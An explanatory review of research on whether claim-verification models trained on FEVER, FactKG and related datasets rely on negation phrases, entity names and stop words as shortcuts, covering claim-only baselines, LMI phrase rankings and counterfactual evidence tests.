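# Do claim-verification models trained on text rely on entity names and stop words?

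## How claim verification works and what counts as a shortcut

Claim verification is the task of predicting whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it. Journalists can spend hours or days checking a single claim by hand. Models that do this automatically are called verifiers. They learn from many labelled examples, but can do well on those examples for the wrong reason. If most training claims that contain "not" are false, a model can score well by answering "refuted" wherever the word appears, whatever the evidence. "Not" is a stop word, one of the very common words that text-processing software often removes. A model can also use named entities this way, meaning people, places, organisations and other things referred to by name. Since 2019 researchers have tried to measure how much verifiers rely on stop words and named entities.

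### The FEVER dataset

The best-studied dataset for the task is FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification). In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) released 185,445 claims with evidence from Wikipedia; a forerunner from 2014 had 106 claims. In *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims*, Thorne (2022) illustrates the task with the FEVER claim "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni". The evidence, a sentence from the film's Wikipedia article, names Peter Yates as the director and Philip D'Antoni as the producer, so the label is Refuted. If the sentence had named D'Antoni as the director, the label would be Supported. If nothing in Wikipedia showed whether the claim was true, the label would be NotEnoughInfo (NEI).

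In the first of two stages of building FEVER, annotators received random sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and wrote short claims, each about a single fact. They then altered their own claims in six ways: paraphrasing them, negating them, making them more general or more specific, or replacing part of them with something similar or dissimilar. For the claim that Barack Obama toured the UK, the guidelines give "Obama has never been to the UK before" as a negation and "Barack Obama visited France" as a similar substitution. Most of FEVER's false claims therefore reflect the habits of a few dozen people repeatedly making true sentences false. The organisers noticed this risk during trials, when most annotators struggled to negate a claim without simply adding "not". They supplied more examples and made the interface highlight any alteration containing "not".

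In the second stage, annotators who knew the source page but not the source sentence looked for evidence and chose the label. They had to judge strictly from the selected sentences, without using their own knowledge. For example, the correct label for "Shakira is Canadian" under the guidelines was NEI, because Wikipedia's description of Shakira as a Colombian singer doesn't rule out a second citizenship. Five annotators labelled the same 7,506 claims with a Fleiss kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

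A complete FEVER system must also find its evidence. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020) describes the usual pipeline, in which one component retrieves documents, another picks sentences from them, and the verifier labels the claim. The competition's main measure, the FEVER score, gives credit for a Supported or Refuted label only if the system also returns a full set of correct evidence. This is stricter than scoring only the labels, but it does not show that the verifier used the evidence, because a system could retrieve the right sentences and still label the claim by its wording.

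### Training and scoring a verifier

A typical verifier starts as a pre-trained language model such as BERT, which has already learned patterns of word use from a large body of text, Wikipedia included. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, for instance, joined each claim and its evidence into one string, with a special token between them, and passed over the training data three times. For each string the model computes a score r for every label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

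p(label j) = exp(r_j) / Σ_i exp(r_i)

Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is −log p(correct label). This loss falls whenever the correct label becomes more probable, regardless of how the model reached its prediction. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses the same two formulas for a model that receives only half of each example.

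NEI claims come without evidence, so the researcher has to supply some. Thorne compared two ways of doing this. The verifier labelled 99% of NEI claims correctly when the sentences were drawn at random from Wikipedia, but 79% when they came from pages that a search system had retrieved for the claim. A random sentence is usually about a different topic from the claim, and the verifier can identify the claim as NEI from that mismatch alone.

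Accuracy is the share of examples that a model labels correctly. It means little without a majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common label. FEVER's training set has 80,035 Supported, 29,775 Refuted and 35,639 NEI claims, so always answering Supported is right 55% of the time. The development and test sets have equal numbers of each label, so the same rule gets 33%. Macro-F1 is harder to inflate by always giving the most common label. It is the unweighted average of each label's F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how often the model is right when it gives that label) and recall (the share of examples with that label that it finds). Always answering Supported on the training set gives a macro-F1 of about 24%, because the other two labels have an F1 of zero.

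Text-only training data can mean claims alone or claims with written evidence. It excludes images, structured knowledge such as database entries, and metadata about the speaker, all of which some fact-checking datasets include. A claim-only model, trained and tested without evidence, cannot verify anything in the sense defined above, so whatever it scores over the baseline must come from the wording of claims or from background knowledge. The claim-only BERT that Schuster and colleagues trained still scored 61.7% on FEVER's development set. A model that receives evidence can do the task properly, but whether it uses shortcuts is an open question.

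### A test for shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine whether the evidence supports the claim. To test for one, researchers can keep the claim fixed, change the evidence so that the correct label changes, and check whether the model's prediction changes too. Thorne illustrates this test with the claim that Damon Albarn's debut album came out in 2014. Evidence that dates the album to 28 April 2014 supports the claim. If the year in the evidence is changed to 2011, the evidence refutes the claim, but the model in the illustration predicts Supported both times.

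A model whose output depends only on the claim gives the same answer to both versions in a pair. The correct answers differ, so at most one of its answers can be right. Its accuracy over a set of such pairs therefore cannot exceed 50%, however well it does on ordinary test data.

How the evidence is edited affects what a test can show. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) argue in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that deleting the evidence, though seemingly easiest, makes a model's behaviour hard to interpret, because the model was trained only on complete pairs. They instead replace one part of the input with the matching part of another, randomly chosen example. This is easy and keeps the format intact, but a verifier could pass by detecting a change of topic, as with the random NEI sentences. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking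 in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) still uses deletion. It checks whether a language model's verdict changes when its supporting evidence is removed, and trains models on inputs with and without that evidence, so their training at least includes the shortened inputs.

Small, targeted edits make a more demanding test, but the edits can be faulty. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) changes an entity or the meaning of the evidence, for example by moving American strikes on Houthi targets from Yemen to Oman. In a human audit of 100 edited passages, 88% met the label-consistency criterion, so some apparent failures on a test like this will be due to faults in the test.

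A pass also doesn't guarantee that the model fully compared the claim with the evidence. A model could get the Albarn pair right by looking for "2014" in the evidence. *When Verification Fails* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which large language models may check only the most prominent condition in a claim and decide on that basis. Such a model does use the evidence, so it will respond correctly to any edit that affects that condition. Detecting the shortcut requires an edit that affects one of the other conditions.

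### "Not", famous names and shared names

Some features predict the label and also carry meaning that a verifier needs. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, sort features by two causal measures. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if the feature were different. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with another label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, because the name "Spielberg" doesn't affect whether the reviewer liked the film. A negation word is often necessary for the correct label but seldom sufficient to produce it.

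Removing "not" from the FEVER claim "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" reverses its meaning, so a verifier's answer should change, and a flipped prediction does not show a fault in the model. Evidence that Johnson spent 13 seasons with the Lakers refutes the claim, while a made-up sentence saying that he played for the Giants and no other team supports it. A model that answers Refuted in both cases is using "not" as a shortcut, because it treats the word as sufficient for that label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts a stricter view, on which any single word that predicts a label is a defect in the data, with the causal view, on which a correlation is spurious when it has no direct causal explanation. The causal view is more useful for negation, since readers need the word to understand the claim.

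It is harder to judge whether relying on a famous name is a shortcut. A pre-trained model may have stored the fact that Tim Roth is English, and it can then label "Tim Roth is an English actor" correctly without evidence. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, accept that world knowledge may be a justifiable part of understanding language, and they contrast it with learned statistical quirks of a dataset. FEVER's rules are stricter. A model that has stored the fact that Shakira is Colombian and answers Refuted to "Shakira is Canadian" gets the example wrong. If the evidence said that Roth was American, a verifier should answer Refuted to the claim that he is English, even though a model that relied on its stored fact would give the true answer. Thorne states that the aim is to assess the relation between claim and evidence,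 not to build a "truth-teller machine". By that standard, recalled knowledge is a shortcut whenever it decides the label in place of the evidence, even if the knowledge is correct.

A verifier has to match names between the claim and the evidence to establish that both concern the same person. Matching becomes a shortcut when the model answers Supported because of the match alone. In the *Bullitt* example, D'Antoni appears in both the claim and the evidence, but the evidence refutes the claim. Swapping the two men's names in the evidence, so that D'Antoni directed and Yates produced, would change the label to Supported while leaving the words almost unchanged. A model that only counts shared words would give the same answer to both versions.

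### Patterns in data, their use by a model, and harm

Three claims need separate evidence: that a dataset contains a pattern, that a model uses it, and that using it reduces accuracy. The literature often treats proof of one as proof of the next, but a model may not use a pattern in its dataset, and if it does, its accuracy may not fall until the pattern changes.

The clearest early evidence of patterns in data came from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Claim verification has the same form, with evidence as premise and claim as hypothesis. In 2018, two groups trained models on hypotheses alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues got 67% accuracy on SNLI, a large dataset of sentences about photographs,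 where the majority baseline is 34%. Poliak and colleagues reached 69% on SNLI and beat the majority baseline on six of ten datasets. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had tended to use certain words for certain labels, a pattern Gururangan and colleagues called annotation artefacts. "Nobody" and "no" signalled contradiction, as did "sleeping", because saying that someone is asleep contradicts most descriptions of what they are doing.

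To see whether models given both sentences use these patterns, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set by whether their hypothesis-only model had labelled each example correctly. One leading full-input model scored 93% on the examples the hypothesis-only model got right and 73% on the rest, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. The gap is suggestive, but examples without a giveaway word may also be harder for other reasons. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested the point directly. They chose examples likely to contain artefacts, kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise by hand to change the label. On the 300 rewritten SNLI examples, RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, was right between 76% and 90% of the time for five of the six possible label changes. For the sixth, neutral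 to entailment, it was right 42% of the time. So RoBERTa mostly used the premise, even though the hypotheses were likely to contain artefacts.

Elazar and colleagues ran their swap test on ten datasets and found that the results depended mainly on the dataset. They also found that as GPT-3, an early large language model, received more worked examples in its prompt, its test accuracy rose but it responded less to swaps, so a model can become more accurate while using half of its input less.

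*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. A test set made by the same annotators in the same way as the training set has the same patterns, so it cannot reveal this failure. A new test set can, but the size of the drop in accuracy depends on how the set was built. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa on pairs of sentences that share most of their words, but in which the first sentence does not entail the second. Its accuracy was 56% on a challenge set and 94% on similar pairs from ordinary data. The challenge set also contained grammatical constructions that were rare in training, so word overlap cannot explain the whole gap.

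The evidence a verifier checks can change without researchers altering it. Schuster and colleagues give the claim "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true of the tennis player Simona Halep until she won in July 2019. Most of FEVER's training claims that contain "failed to" are labelled Refuted. A verifier that relied on the phrase would have labelled this claim Refuted both before and after her win, and would have been right only after it.

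## Negation phrases in FEVER claims

"Failed to" is one of many phrases in FEVER's claims that predict a label. Schuster and colleagues looked for such phrases because their BERT model had done surprisingly well when it read only the claims. It scored 61.7% on the development set, where the majority baseline was 33.3%. NSMN, the leading system in the FEVER competition, also read evidence and scored 69.7%. Decomposable attention, the evidence-reading model in Thorne and colleagues' baseline system, scored 52.1%.

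This comparison understates how useful evidence is. The decomposable attention system had to find its own evidence in Wikipedia, and it had found no correct evidence in 58% of a sample of 961 errors. When Thorne and colleagues gave the same model the annotators' evidence, its accuracy rose to 81%. This does not explain the claim-only score, which could come from the wording of the claims or from facts the model had already learned.

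### Ranking phrases by local mutual information

To find wording that gives the label away, Schuster and colleagues counted bigrams, which are sequences of two words, in the training claims. They ranked the bigrams by local mutual information (LMI), which for a phrase w and a label l is

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l|w) / p(l) )

Here p(l|w) is the share of the phrase's occurrences that fall in claims with label l, and p(l) is the same share for all phrases. The logarithm is positive if the phrase occurs with the label more often than average, zero if as often, and negative if less often. The other factor, p(w, l), gives more weight to common phrases. It is the number of times the phrase occurs with the label, divided by the number of occurrences of all phrases in the dataset.

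The following counts are invented to show the calculation. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 phrase occurrences, 2,000 of them in Refuted claims, so p(l) is 0.2. The logarithms are natural.

| Phrase (invented counts) | Occurrences | In Refuted claims | Share Refuted | Logarithm | LMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | log(0.80/0.2) = 1.386 | 0.0080 × 1.386 = 0.0111 |
| to be | 120 | 60 | 0.50 | log(0.50/0.2) = 0.916 | 0.0060 × 0.916 = 0.0055 |
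| neglected to | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | log(1.00/0.2) = 1.609 | 0.0002 × 1.609 = 0.0003 |
| in the | 300 | 60 | 0.20 | log(0.20/0.2) = 0 | 0.0060 × 0 = 0 |

Ranking phrases by share alone would put "neglected to" first on the basis of two claims. That pattern could be a coincidence, and it would hardly affect a model's accuracy anyway. LMI ranks "neglected to" well below "to be", which is a much weaker sign of a Refuted claim but occurs sixty times as often. "In the" is the most common phrase, but its LMI is zero because it doesn't help predict the label.

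In FEVER itself, these ten bigrams had the highest LMI for Refuted:

| Phrase | LMI (millionths) | Share Refuted, training set | Share Refuted, development set |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 1,478 | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 721 | 90% | 96% |
| does not | 680 | 78% | 68% |
| refused to | 638 | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | 613 | 88% | 96% |
| only ever | 526 | 86% | 82% |
| incapable being | 511 | 89% | 96% |
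| to be | 438 | 50% | 65% |
| unable to | 369 | 88% | 95% |
| not have | 352 | 78% | 92% |

("Incapable being" is presumably "incapable of being" without the "of".)

"Did not" ranks first because it is much more common than the six phrases that have a higher share of Refuted claims in training. "To be" is also on the list because it is common. Based on the LMI values, it occurs roughly three times as often as "unable to". Only half of its occurrences are in Refuted claims, but that is still well above the 20% of all FEVER training claims that are Refuted. Some of its association with Refuted probably comes from longer phrases such as "yet to be".

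These phrases predict Refuted in both the training and development sets, so relying on them could have raised BERT's score on the development set. The shares are mostly higher in the development set, partly because a third of its claims are Refuted. Schuster and colleagues also compared the two sets over a longer list of phrases. The correlation between the training and development shares was between 0.5 and 0.8 for the 50 to 100 bigrams most strongly tied to Refuted or Supported, and it fell at around the 400th bigram.

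They then estimated how many development claims such phrases could affect. Of the Refuted claims, 57.6% contained at least one of the 1,000 top-ranked training bigrams, and in 59.5% of those claims the phrase was associated with the Refuted label. A model could therefore get 34.3% of Refuted claims right from a phrase alone. The figure was 32.8% for Supported claims and 16.2% for NEI claims, for an average of 28%. A model that labelled all of these correctly and guessed the rest would score about 52%, so BERT probably used more than these bigrams to reach 61.7%.

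### How the annotators' edits produced the phrases

Schuster and colleagues trace the negation phrases to the way FEVER's annotators turned true claims into false ones. The labelling rules help explain why negation became so closely tied to the Refuted label. Replacing a detail in a true claim often produces a claim that evidence can't refute. According to the rules, a list of someone's films or jobs may be incomplete, so a sentence describing a person as an actor does not refute the claim that they are a lawyer. Similarly, evidence that Barack Obama toured the UK does not refute "Barack Obama visited France". Negating a true claim is more reliable, because the evidence for the original claim refutes the negated version. "Only ever" has a similar effect, because evidence of any other job refutes the claim that someone has only ever been an actor.

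Seven of the ten phrases do not contain "not". The annotation interface highlighted that word, which may have led some annotators to use "refused to" or "incapable of" instead. If so, the highlighting spread the signal over more phrases without removing it. Four of the ten, "did not", "does not", "to be" and "not have", contain only words on common stop-word lists. Deleting stop words would therefore remove some of the strongest cues in FEVER.

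The phrases for the other two labels are weaker but seem to have similar origins. Claims containing "least one" were Supported 90% of the time in training and 77% of the time in the development set. For "person who", the figures were 90% and 61%. Both phrases seem to come from the instruction to make a claim more general, which keeps a true claim true. For example, if Obama toured the UK, he visited at least one country. The list for NEI includes "award winning" and "finished college", which may come from annotators adding details that Wikipedia does not mention.

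Three of the top ten phrases for NEI are people's names: Wyatt Earp, Will Ferrell and Tim Rice. Between 41% and 46% of their training occurrences were in NEI claims, compared with 25% of all training claims. None of the three names occurs in the development claims. Thorne and colleagues put all the claims written from a given Wikipedia page in the same part of the dataset, so most claims about Will Ferrell are probably in one part. A model that learned to associate his name with NEI would gain nothing from it on the development set. A country's name can occur in claims about many people, and "United States" does appear in both sets, but it is a weak cue. In training, 64% of its occurrences were in Supported claims, compared with 55% of all claims. The claim-only score on FEVER is therefore much better evidence that models use negation phrases as a shortcut than that they use names as one.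 Names could still help a model by prompting it to recall facts.

### Does the model simply know the facts?

To estimate how much stored knowledge adds to a claim-only score, Schuster and colleagues trained two versions of InferSent, an older and smaller model than BERT, on FEVER's claims alone. InferSent represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers. One version started with GloVe vectors, which other researchers had computed from how often words occur near each other in a large body of text. These vectors contain some information about the world, because names often occur near words for nationalities and professions. The other version started with random vectors, which contain no such information.

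InferSent scored 57.3% with the GloVe vectors and 54.1% with the random ones. The random version could learn only from the training claims and their labels, but it still beat the baseline by 21 points, compared with 24 for the GloVe version. A claim-only model therefore does not need outside knowledge to do well on FEVER. The knowledge in the GloVe vectors seems to have added at most 3 points, and even that gain may not reflect knowledge of facts. GloVe gives words with related meanings similar vectors, so a model that has learned to treat "refused to" as a sign of Refuted could do the same with "declined to".

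The experiment provides little evidence about larger pre-trained models. Schuster and colleagues used InferSent because BERT was trained on Wikipedia, the source of FEVER's claims, and they had no simple way to remove that knowledge. BERT scored 4.4 points more than InferSent with GloVe vectors. The difference could come from recalled facts or from better handling of word order and longer phrases. A model that remembers much more than BERT might label most FEVER claims from memory, with little need for the phrases.

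*FACTKG* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar comparison with a larger model. It introduces a dataset of about 108,000 claims built from DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and BlueBERT on the claims alone. BlueBERT is a version of BERT trained on biomedical text, and they describe it as not trained on Wikipedia. BERT scored 65.2% and BlueBERT 59.9%, against a majority baseline of 51.4%, so BlueBERT still beat the baseline by more than 8 points. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap between the two models to BERT's knowledge of Wikipedia. That is plausible, but biomedical text also differs from the claims in style and vocabulary, so the 5-point gap does not measure factual knowledge alone.

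### Memory and training on FactKG

FactKG also allows a comparison between models trained on its claims and models that were not. A zero-shot language model receives a claim and an instruction to answer true or false, without any examples from the dataset. It cannot learn which phrases go with which label in FactKG, so its score mostly reflects recalled facts and judgments of plausibility. A fine-tuned model can use recalled facts too, but it can also learn cues from thousands of labelled claims. The table includes results from two later studies, *FactGenius* (Gautam, 2024) and *Fact or Fiction?* (Opsahl, 2024), and all the models in it received claims without evidence.

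| Model | Trained on FactKG's claims? | All claims | Claims with negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (Gautam) | No | 61% | 53% |
| Flan-T5 (Kim and colleagues) | No | 62.7% | 55.0% |
| BlueBERT (Kim and colleagues) | Yes | 59.9% | 58.9% |
| BERT (Kim and colleagues) | Yes | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| RoBERTa (Gautam) | Yes | 68% | 54% |
| BERT (Opsahl) | Yes | 69.0% | 64.2% |

The two zero-shot models beat the baseline by 10 or 11 points, so memorized facts and plausibility help somewhat. Fine-tuned BERT beat Llama-3-8B by 4 points in one study and 8 in the other. BERT has about 110 million parameters and Llama-3-8B has 8 billion, so BERT is unlikely to store more facts, and its advantage probably comes from training on the claims. Some of that advantage could come from cues in how Kim and colleagues made false claims. They often replaced an entity with another of the same type that was more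 than four links away in DBpedia, which could produce unlikely combinations. But fine-tuning also teaches a model how often to answer true, so the difference between the two models' scores does not isolate the effect of the cues.

Negation should be a less reliable cue in FactKG than in FEVER, because Kim and colleagues added negations to false claims as well as true ones, and negating a simple false claim makes it true. Both BERT models scored about 64% on claims with negation, about 10 points above the zero-shot models, which suggests that they learned something from the wording of these claims. But RoBERTa, trained on the same dataset, did no better than the zero-shot models on claims with negation.

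Opsahl also gave GPT-4o claims without evidence, and it classified between 73% and 76% of them correctly, more than any fine-tuned claim-only model in the table. This fits the idea that a larger model recalls more, but the test used only 100 claims, so the margin of error is about 8 points either way. The prompt also included example claims with answers, so GPT-4o had seen a little of the dataset.

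### Claims written by other people

In some other datasets, the claims come from politicians, journalists or social media users instead of annotators. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, Thorne and Vlachos (2020) trained RoBERTa on three datasets, once with claims alone and once with each claim and its accompanying text.

| Dataset | Claim alone | Claim and text |
|---|---|---|
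| FEVER, three labels | 61.50% | 88.93% |
| FEVER without NEI claims | 79.09% | 92.24% |
| MultiFC | 46.02% | 44.83% |
| Liar-Plus, all labels | 28.74% | 20.48% |
| Liar-Plus, true or false | 72.59% | 70.48% |

The claim-only score for FEVER with three labels is almost the same as Schuster and colleagues' 61.7%, so the result does not depend on one model or research group. Without NEI claims, the claim-only model covers 58% of the distance from the majority baseline (50%) to a perfect score, compared with 42% when all three labels are included. The wording of FEVER's claims evidently separates Supported from Refuted better than it identifies NEI, which agrees with Schuster and colleagues' finding that fewer NEI claims contain a telling phrase.

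On the other two datasets, MultiFC and Liar-Plus, RoBERTa did better without the accompanying text. MultiFC contains claims from 26 fact-checking websites, and Liar-Plus contains claims checked by PolitiFact, with justifications taken from its articles. Thorne and Vlachos argue that the patterns in these claims reflect political viewpoints, whereas those in FEVER reflect its annotators' mental shortcuts, which they consider the more serious problem. They do not give majority baselines for MultiFC or Liar-Plus, so it is hard to tell how much RoBERTa learned from the claims.

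These results also don't prove that the accompanying text is useless. *MultiFC* (Augenstein, Lioma and colleagues, 2019) reported significant gains from evidence on the same dataset, using a model that learned to rank evidence pages and predict the label together. For Liar-Plus, *ExClaim* (2023) lists an earlier network that reached 82% on a two-label version of the task, against 70% for RoBERTa with the justifications. RoBERTa's 20% on all six labels is also close to random guessing, so it seems to have learned little from the longer input. A different model or training procedure might have learned more.

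Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, found another case where a model using only claims did best. On ClimateCheck, a dataset of social media claims about climate, their most accurate model was Longformer, fine-tuned on claims without evidence. It scored 61.8%, higher than the language models that read retrieved evidence and the top two systems from a 2025 fact-checking competition. On SciFact, a set of biomedical claims written by experts, the fine-tuned claim-only models stayed below 47%, while the runner-up from that competition scored 70.2%.

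Poor retrieval explains part of the ClimateCheck result. The systems had to search 394,269 scientific abstracts, and none returned more than 12% of the relevant ones in its top five results. When Usmanova and colleagues replaced the retrieved evidence with evidence chosen by annotators, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points across models. Longformer had also been trained on ClimateCheck's labels, unlike the language models.

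Even within one dataset, FactKG, the advantage from evidence can vary widely. Kim and colleagues' system, which had to find the relevant facts in DBpedia, scored 77.7%, 12.5 points more than their claim-only BERT. Opsahl used a simpler rule, giving BERT every fact directly linked to an entity in the claim. BERT then scored 93.5%, 24.5 points more than without those facts. A small gap between a claim-only model and a system with evidence may therefore mean only that the system is bad at finding evidence.

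### What a claim-only score proves

A high claim-only score shows that the claims in a dataset contain information about their labels and that a model can learn to use it, but not that a model trained with evidence relies on that information. As Elazar and colleagues stress, these are two different models, and the claim-only model had only the claims to learn from.

Srikanth and Rudinger compare this to a person learning a task from examples that make cheating possible. The person has to cheat if the examples leave out the information needed to do the task properly, but may still learn to do it properly if that information is there. In natural language inference, RoBERTa labelled 70% of SNLI examples correctly from the hypothesis alone and 91% with the premise as well. It was also generally more confident in the correct label when it had the premise, which would not happen if it had learned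 to ignore premises. They treated this only as a hint that RoBERTa used the premises, and their test with rewritten premises then supported it.

On FEVER without NEI claims, RoBERTa was right 92% of the time with evidence and 79% of the time without it. So for at least 13% of claims, the model with evidence was right and the claim-only model was wrong. The evidence must have made a difference to many of these predictions. For the claims that both models got right, the scores are not enough to tell whether the model with evidence compared the claim with the evidence or only reacted to "did not". Testing this requires changing the evidence while keeping the claim the same. Schuster and colleagues did this with reversed pairs, and the accuracy of FEVER-trained models fell sharply.

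With all three labels, the gap on FEVER is 27 points, but some of it may come from shortcuts in the evidence. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained a verifier on SciFact with a fixed placeholder as the evidence for every NEI claim. It identified NEI claims perfectly when tested with the same placeholder, but identified none when the evidence was related sentences that did not settle the claim. Thorne and Vlachos instead used random sentences from the Wikipedia page closest to each NEI claim, but some of those sentences may still have been far enough off topic to reveal the label.

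Srikanth and Rudinger, citing earlier work, note that a low claim-only score does not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. A claim-only model never sees the evidence, so it cannot reveal shortcuts that depend on it, such as counting the words that the claim and evidence share.

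## What stop words contribute to a verdict

Standard stop-word lists include both neutral words, such as "the", "is", "a" and "and", and logical words, such as "not", "no" and "only". The neutral words are mostly grammatical, and a reader can usually understand a claim without them. The logical words matter much more to a claim's meaning, and leaving one out can reverse it.

Stop word lists come from search engines. *Stop Removing Stopwords* (Dickinson, 2026) traces them to the 1950s, when Hans Peter Luhn of IBM argued that very common words are of little use for telling documents apart. Removing these words also made document files 30 to 50% smaller. A search engine loses little by ignoring "not", because the same pages are relevant to a claim and its negation, but a verifier has to distinguish the two.

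### Deleting stop words from a claim

Snowball's *An English stop word list* contains "no", "nor", "not" and "only". Nothman, Qin and Yurchak (2018), in *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages*, compared 52 English lists and found "not" on most of them. Of the 2,066 words on at least one list, only 64 are on more than 80% of the lists.

Schuster and colleagues' reversed pairs include the claim "Aristotle did not visit Athens". Deleting the words on Snowball's stop-word list leaves "Aristotle visit Athens". The list in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, includes "not" but omits "did", so using it leaves "Aristotle did visit Athens", a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning. Evidence that Aristotle studied in Athens refutes the original claim but supports both shortened versions.

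Other claims become identical to their negations. "Paris Hilton is a recording artist" and "Paris Hilton is not a recording artist" both become "Paris Hilton recording artist" under either list, so a model given the same evidence must answer both the same way. A claim with "didn't" can keep its negation where the same claim with "did not" loses it, because many programs split "didn't" into "did" and "n't", and Nothman and colleagues found "n't" on only one of the 52 lists.

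The choice of list also affects which of FEVER's ten most telling phrases for Refuted consist only of stop words:

| Phrase | Only stop words on Snowball's list? | Only stop words on scikit-learn's list? |
|---|---|---|
| did not | Yes | No |
| does not | Yes | No |
| to be | Yes | Yes |
| not have | Yes | Yes |
| yet to | No | Yes |
| only ever | No | Yes |
| refused to, failed to, incapable being, unable to | No | No |

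The count is four out of ten with either list, but only "to be" and "not have" qualify under both.

Neutral stop words also predict labels in FEVER, though less strongly. Schuster and colleagues' top ten phrases for NEI include "and it" and "and he". In the training set, 42% of the occurrences of "and it" and 38% of those of "and he" were in NEI claims, while 25% of all claims were NEI. In the development set, the shares were 73% and 59%, while 33% of all claims were NEI. The phrases may come from annotators joining a second statement to a claim that Wikipedia doesn't settle.

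### Smit's phrase rules for ExPred

These counts describe the claims but don't show how a verifier uses them. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Finding Shortcuts to a black-box model using Frequent Sequence Mining*, Smit (2023) tried to connect the two by testing common word sequences on ExPred, a verifier that Zhang, Rudra and Anand introduced in 2021. ExPred works in two stages. One network selects the parts of a document that bear on the claim, while also learning to predict the label. A second network then makes the final prediction from the claim and the selected text. Users can therefore see which evidence ExPred selected, but the second network could still base its answer on the claim's wording.

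ExPred was trained on a version of FEVER without NEI (not enough information) claims. In this task, according to *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (2021), a model receives a claim and a document, labels the claim and extracts its evidence. This version of FEVER has 97,957 examples, according to *Why do you think that?* (2020). According to Smit, 73% of examples are Supported, which makes the majority baseline 73%.

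Smit separated the Supported and Refuted examples and used a program to find sequences of one to four words that recurred in each part. Sequences common in both parts counted as neutral. The rest became candidate rules, such as "if the claim contains 'has yet to', the label is Refuted". Two measures describe a rule for a sequence s:

support(s) = examples containing s / all examples

confidence(s → Refuted) = examples containing s with the label Refuted / examples containing s

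Support measures how common a sequence is and is unrelated to the label Supported. "Has yet to" had a support of 0.32%, or roughly 310 examples. Confidence measures how well a sequence predicts a label. Smit calculated it once with the dataset's labels and once with ExPred's predictions.

The most common neutral words were "and" (78% support), "the" (70%), "is" (58%) and "a" (57%). It is unlikely that 78% of FEVER's short claims contain "and". The program also found sequences such as "for which she received", which read more like Wikipedia articles than claims, so Smit probably counted words in the evidence as well.

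A word that occurs under both labels can still help predict the verdict. For example, "to be" is one of the ten phrases most indicative of Refuted in FEVER, but Smit's method could classify it as neutral because it occurs in claims with every label.

The next table shows the ten strongest rules, all of which had a confidence of 100% in the dataset. The last two columns give the phrase that Smit substituted in a later test and the resulting "success" rate.

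| Phrase | ExPred's answer | Substitute | "Success" |
|---|---|---|---|
| has yet to | Refuted, 100% | has acted | 90% |
| There is a | Supported, 90% | There is not a | 89% |
| was incapable of | Refuted, 97% | was nominated for | 89% |
| does not have | Refuted, 85% | does have | 83% |
| is incapable of being | Refuted, 94% | was in a | 78% |
| is only a | Refuted, 99% | is not a | 77% |
| was unable to | Refuted, 95% | was in the | 76% |
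| is not a | Refuted, 100% | is also a | 74% |
| has only ever been | Refuted, 99% | has also been | 62% |
| is exclusively | Refuted, 99% | is | 60% |

ExPred answered Refuted every time a claim contained "is not a" or "has yet to". Smit takes high confidence as a sign that the model relies heavily on a phrase. But if every claim with "is not a" really is Refuted, a verifier that checks each claim against its evidence will also answer Refuted every time. Supported claims that contain the phrase are needed to tell whether a verifier relies on the phrase or on the evidence, and by Smit's count the dataset had none.

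That count may be wrong. Schuster and colleagues found that only 78% of occurrences of "does not" in FEVER, with all three labels included, were in Refuted claims. Leaving out NEI claims would raise the share, but probably not to 100%. Smit ignored sequences below a minimum frequency, so a phrase with a few Supported examples could have appeared only on the Refuted list.

"There is a" is the only rule in the table made up entirely of neutral stop words. ExPred predicted Supported for 90% of the claims containing it, 17 percentage points above the share of Supported examples in the dataset. Like "least one", the phrase could come from the instruction to make claims more general.

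### What the substitutions measured

Smit then replaced each phrase with another, usually one of opposite meaning, and reported success rates between 60% and 90%. Smit defines success as the model labelling the altered claim incorrectly, but also writes that reversing a claim's meaning should change the prediction, and that the results show it often does.

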